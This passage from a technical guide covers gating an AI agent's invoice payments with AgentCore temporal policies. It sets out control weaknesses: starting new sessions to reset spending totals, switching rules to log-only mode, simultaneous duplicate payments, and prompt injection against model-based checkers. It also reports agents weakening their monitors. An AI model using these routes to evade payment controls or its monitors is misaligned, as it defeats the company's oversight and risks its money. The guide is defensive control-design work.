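    action == AgentCore::Action::"Payables___pay_invoice",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"GATEWAY-ARN"
)
when temporal {
    exists (paid: Long).
        (sum x for (x: Long), (p: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 24h (
                AgentCore::Action::"Payables___pay_invoice"::request{
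                    eventResource: resource, input.amount: x
                } && tp(p)))) == paid
        && paid > 2000
};

// Let the agent ask for an approval
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Payables___get_approval",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"GATEWAY-ARN"
);
```

The first policy permits a payment if an approval for the same invoice, payee and amount arrived within the last hour and no payment of that invoice has succeeded since. The second adds up all payment amounts authorised in the last 24 hours, including the current one. The time point *p* distinguishes payments of the same amount, so that each one counts. The third is necessary because the gateway refuses any call that no policy permits, and a refused approval request would never produce a response event.

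With every payment in one session, the rules give these results:

| Request | Total including this request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $450 with no approval | $450 | Refuse |
| Pay $450, approved 10 minutes ago | $450 | Allow |
| Pay the same invoice again | $900 | Refuse, because the approval has been used |
| Pay three more approved invoices for $450 | $1,800 | Allow all three |
| Pay a fifth approved invoice for $450 | $2,250 | Refuse |
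| Pay an approved invoice for $200 | $2,000 | Allow |

The last row depends on whether refused requests count towards the budget, which AWS describes in two ways. In its authoring guide, request events cover only calls that the gateway authorised, so the refused $450 doesn't count. In its post on writing policies from natural language, they cover every attempt, even refused ones. On that reading, the refused payments would use up the budget and the $200 invoice would have to wait, and an agent that mistakenly asked to pay $10,000 would lose its whole budget for the next 24 hours.

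The units also need care. If the payment tool counts in cents, a limit of 2000 means $20.

### Why the cap has to be a forbid

Unlike the forbid above, a permit with a cap inside it stops working as a limit once a second permit covers the same action. One applicable permit is enough to allow a request, even if the request exceeds the cap in another.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) contains an example of this mistake. It describes an agent that trades shares for a private bank's clients. One permit allows a trade if the agent looked up a market price in the last 30 seconds, and another allows a trade if the session's total is below $60,000. An agent with a fresh price could keep trading above $60,000, because the first permit would still allow it.

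The same post has two more errors in its rules. The $60,000 cap adds up a cost field from price lookups instead of trades. The rule that should withdraw trading rights 15 minutes after the last contact with a human adviser has its condition reversed, so recent contact removes those rights. All three policies look reasonable beside the sentences that explain them. The natural-language post follows a safer convention, in which rules that grant an ability become permits and rules that limit one become forbids.

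### Missing history and new sessions

Incomplete history has opposite effects under the two accounts-payable rules. The separation rule requires evidence of an approval, so the gateway refuses the payment if that evidence is missing. Under the spending rule, the gateway refuses a payment only if it has evidence of earlier payments, so missing evidence leads it to allow the payment.

This makes AgentCore's sessions a serious problem for the total. The caller supplies the session identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. An agent that has paid $1,800 could start another session and pay $1,800 more. AWS warns that, for this reason, a limit on the number of calls does not protect against a determined caller. For the separation rule, a new session only means the agent has to ask Omar again.

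A separation rule written as a forbid would have the same weakness as the total. If the policy refused approval to the agent that recorded the invoice, that agent could record it in one session and approve it in the next. This is another reason to require positive evidence of a separate party.

The company can reduce the problem by having a trusted application, rather than the agent, choose the identifier. AWS suggests a fixed identifier for each user for a daily budget. AgentCore also preserves the original caller and session when work passes between its components within one AWS account and region. If Ruth's agents all start from her login and a fixed identifier, their payments count towards one total, but agents with their own logins still have separate totals. AWS confirms that Dogwood policies in AgentCore can't enforce a cap across sessions.

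Using one long session for each owner would also make busy agents queue, because the gateway can authorise only one request at a time in each session. AWS recommends short sessions for this reason. A gateway with no authentication is worse, because all callers who send the same identifier share one history. One agent's payments could then use up another's budget, and one agent's approval could allow another's payment.

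When somebody adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore also ends every open session under those policies, and the next session starts with no history. If an administrator corrects an unrelated rule at 3 p.m., every agent gets a new $2,000 limit for the rest of the day. Approvals are lost too, but that only causes delay.

For these reasons, the firm limit should be in the company's own ledger, where the payment tool can check the amount against a single total for each owner and reserve it. The Dogwood rule can remain as an early check that stops a runaway agent within a session.

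### Windows, quotas and parallel calls

A temporal condition can cover at most 24 hours. That is enough for an approval that lasts an hour or a rolling daily limit, but not for the monthly limit of $15,000 or a limit on disclosures that never resets. It is also too short to check on Thursday who recorded an invoice on Monday, so the approval service has to get that from the invoice database. Each window is measured back from the current request, so Dogwood can't yet reset a total at midnight, although InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add windows tied to the clock.

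AWS allows 25 temporal policies in each policy engine and three temporal operators in each policy. A company with 300 suppliers can't write a separate policy for each, but one policy can add up only the earlier payments whose payee matches the current one, which gives every supplier its own total under a shared limit. Setting different limits for different suppliers would quickly use up the 25 policies, so those limits fit better in the ledger.

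A rule that works on one call at a time can fail when an agent sends several together. InfoQ describes AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up response events, all three go through, because no transfer has finished and there are no responses to count. If it adds up request events, it blocks the third. The accounts-payable cap counts requests for this reason.

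The separation rule still has the weakness, because it uses response events to decide whether an approval has been used. If A sends the same payment twice in quick succession, the first hasn't finished when the gateway authorises the second, and the company may pay invoice 117 twice on one approval. Changing "response" to "request" doesn't fix this, because the current request would match its own event and the gateway would refuse every payment. The company can add a forbid that applies when there is more than one payment request for the same invoice in 24 hours. This also blocks a genuine retry after a failure, so an idempotency key is better protection if the bank supports one.

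The count operator counts events, not people, so a rule that requires two approvals would accept two from the same person. InfoQ lists an operator in the open-source language that counts distinct values, but AWS's documentation for AgentCore includes only the plain count and warns against using it to require several parties. A company that wants two approvers should have the approval service check that they are different people and return a single result.

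### What the company can no longer prove

Cedar's designers kept it simple partly so that programs could analyse its policies. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this as one reason NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for its agent sandbox. Comparing two sets of Cedar policies is decidable, so a program can always work out whether one allows something the other doesn't. A company can use this to confirm, before changing a rule, that the new version gives no agent more access than the old one.

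This analysis doesn't work on temporal conditions, which InfoQ reports is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. The company could still prove that only agents with the payer role can call the payment tool and that no payment can exceed $500, as long as it writes those two rules in plain Cedar. It couldn't use the same analysis to prove that no sequence of calls can exceed the $2,000 limit.

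The company should therefore write every rule that doesn't need history in Cedar and keep those that do few and short. It will have to test the temporal rules with examples. Research may eventually narrow the gap. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine for agents that keeps history and comes with computer-checked proofs. But a proof that an engine applies its rules correctly wouldn't have revealed that AWS's example added up price lookups.

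AWS intends its open-source Dogwood interpreter for experiments, not production. An operator who runs Dogwood outside AgentCore must supply trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep different customers' histories separate. Evaluation can also slow as the log grows.

### Other ways to decide

Oracle's prototype puts every action through two checks. The first compares the action with the task the user gave the agent. The second applies company policy through Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose open-source engine that evaluates a company's rules against the facts it receives. If a user asks for this month's sales report, the agent may read the report but not delete it, even if the user has permission to do both. If the agent tries to read another team's private report, the first check may allow it, because the action is still reading a report, but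 the second refuses it. Oracle's ordinary cloud permissions then also apply.

For the two payment rules, OPA's advantage is that the company chooses the facts. The gate can send OPA the full history of an invoice and Ruth's total for the month across all her agents, so the rules aren't limited to a session or a 24-hour window. But the company has to build the ledger that supplies those facts, and it has to reserve the money itself. A company that already has a reliable ledger would probably do better with OPA, while one without a ledger can get a basic history from AgentCore.

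A language model can judge actions in place of fixed rules or alongside them. *AgentSpec* (2025), an early rule language for agents, combines the two. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition such as an amount above a threshold, and a response, which can be a request for user confirmation or a review by a model. A model can help with questions that can't be answered by comparing fields. For example, it might flag an invoice for roof repairs as implausible for a company that rents one floor of an office block.

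*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the main argument against relying on a model to check an agent's work. The checker has to process the same untrusted text as the agent, so an attacker can address instructions to it too. Fixed checks need only some logging and a comparison. Shah and Kathrotia also describe a compromise in which a model extracts facts from the text and a fixed rule makes the decision. The cumulative total and the approver's identity are already recorded in a ledger, so neither rule needs a model.

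### Who controls the gate

A gate moves power from the agent to whoever can change the gate. Any of several kinds of access would let one person or agent defeat both rules.

| Access | What one party could do with it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rules or limits | Raise the daily limit to $20,000, or reset every total by changing any temporal rule | A second person approves each change |
| Switch a rule to log-only mode | Leave the rule in place but stop it from refusing anything | The same approval as for deleting the rule |
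| Choose session identifiers | Start a new total at any time | A trusted application assigns them |
| Run the approval service | Report any approver as a separate party | Its operators can't request payments |
| Edit the ledger | Remove payments from the total, or add an approval | Nobody can edit or delete entries |

The switch to log-only mode is easy to overlook because a list of the company's policies would still show the spending limit. Whoever reviews changes should therefore see each rule's mode as well as its text.

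Agents should have none of this access. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping active approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent can't modify, because an agent can change its files and memory, and restoring an earlier state of a task can cut off part of the session's history. In their design, each record also contains a digest of the one before it, so deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain. But they assume that the operator of the store is honest. An administrator who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every digest, so the company should regularly send the latest digest to somebody outside the administrator's control, such as its auditor.

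New tools for drafting rules complicate the separation. Greenlight uses a language model to propose policies from a company's procedures and its logs of tool calls, and developers can start it from inside coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It can also suggest updates based on recent activity, so if an agent has spent a month splitting payments, splitting could look like ordinary work. Greenlight's teams review each proposal before it takes effect, and in an accounts department the reviewer should be someone who doesn't own the agents.

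The reviewer has to check that the rule serves its purpose. AWS's tool for translating written policies into Dogwood returns each rule beside the sentence it came from. It confirms that the rule is well formed and that the tools and fields it names exist, but not that the rule does what its author meant. The reversed condition in the private bank example could pass these checks.

### Log-only mode

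AgentCore can run a policy in log-only mode, in which the gateway records whether the policy would have allowed each action but doesn't enforce the result. A company can use this to count how many genuine invoices a $2,000 limit would block before enforcing the limit. AWS advises against switching existing production policies to this mode, because the gateway would stop enforcing them. The company should add the new rules in log-only mode and keep enforcing the old $500 cap.

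The log will tend to overstate how much the spending rule would block. Suppose agents make five payments of $450 in the morning and one of $100 in the afternoon. Under enforcement, the gateway would refuse the fifth payment, leaving the total at $1,800, and later allow the $100. In log-only mode, the fifth payment goes through and raises the total to $2,250, so the log shows two refusals instead of one. For a fair estimate, the company can replay the day's payments in order, leaving out of the running total each one the rule would have refused.

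Log-only mode also can't show how agents behave after a refusal. In the refund tests by Stettler and colleagues, some agents didn't recover when a gate stopped them. An agent might abandon the invoice, keep retrying or look for another way to pay. The company can find out only by refusing some calls in a test environment.

Old logs are of limited use for replays. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed existing agent records through a monitor for rules about sequences. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. A company that wants to test a one-hour approval rule has to start recording approvals and timestamps well before the test. When a company changes an existing rule, Greenlight can show which recorded calls the new version would block. Pogorelec's report doesn't cover whether this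 works for temporal rules.

### Tests before enforcement

Cedar's tools can't prove the temporal rules correct, so the company needs tests designed to break them. Each test below has a definite right answer.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Pay with an approval for another invoice, payee or amount | Refuse |
| Pay with an approval that is 61 minutes old | Refuse |
| Have one of Ruth's agents approve another's invoice | Refuse |
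| Bring the total to exactly $2,000, then try to pay $1 more | Allow, then refuse |
| Request a payment of −$500 | Refuse, and leave the total unchanged |
| Send ten approved $450 payments at the same moment | Allow four |
| Send the same approved payment twice at the same moment | Pay once |
| Pay $1,800, start a new session and request $450 | Refuse |
| Change an unrelated rule, then request $450 | Refuse, if the total was already $1,800 |
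| Call the bank directly with the agent's own credentials | Fail |

On their own, the illustrative Dogwood policies would fail several of these tests. A new session or a changed rule would reset the total. An approved negative payment would lower it, unless the company adds a plain Cedar rule against amounts of zero or less. Two simultaneous copies of one payment could both go through. The company should therefore test the whole system, including the ledger, the approval service and the bank, and repeat the tests whenever it changes any of those parts.

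Once the tests pass, the company can switch on enforcement for one agent with a small account balance and then extend it to the others. AgentCore ends open sessions whenever somebody updates a temporal policy, so switching on enforcement may reset the totals and is best done when no payments are in progress. The company should also monitor how long each decision takes, which AgentCore reports, because staff may look for a way around a gate that becomes slow at the end of the month.
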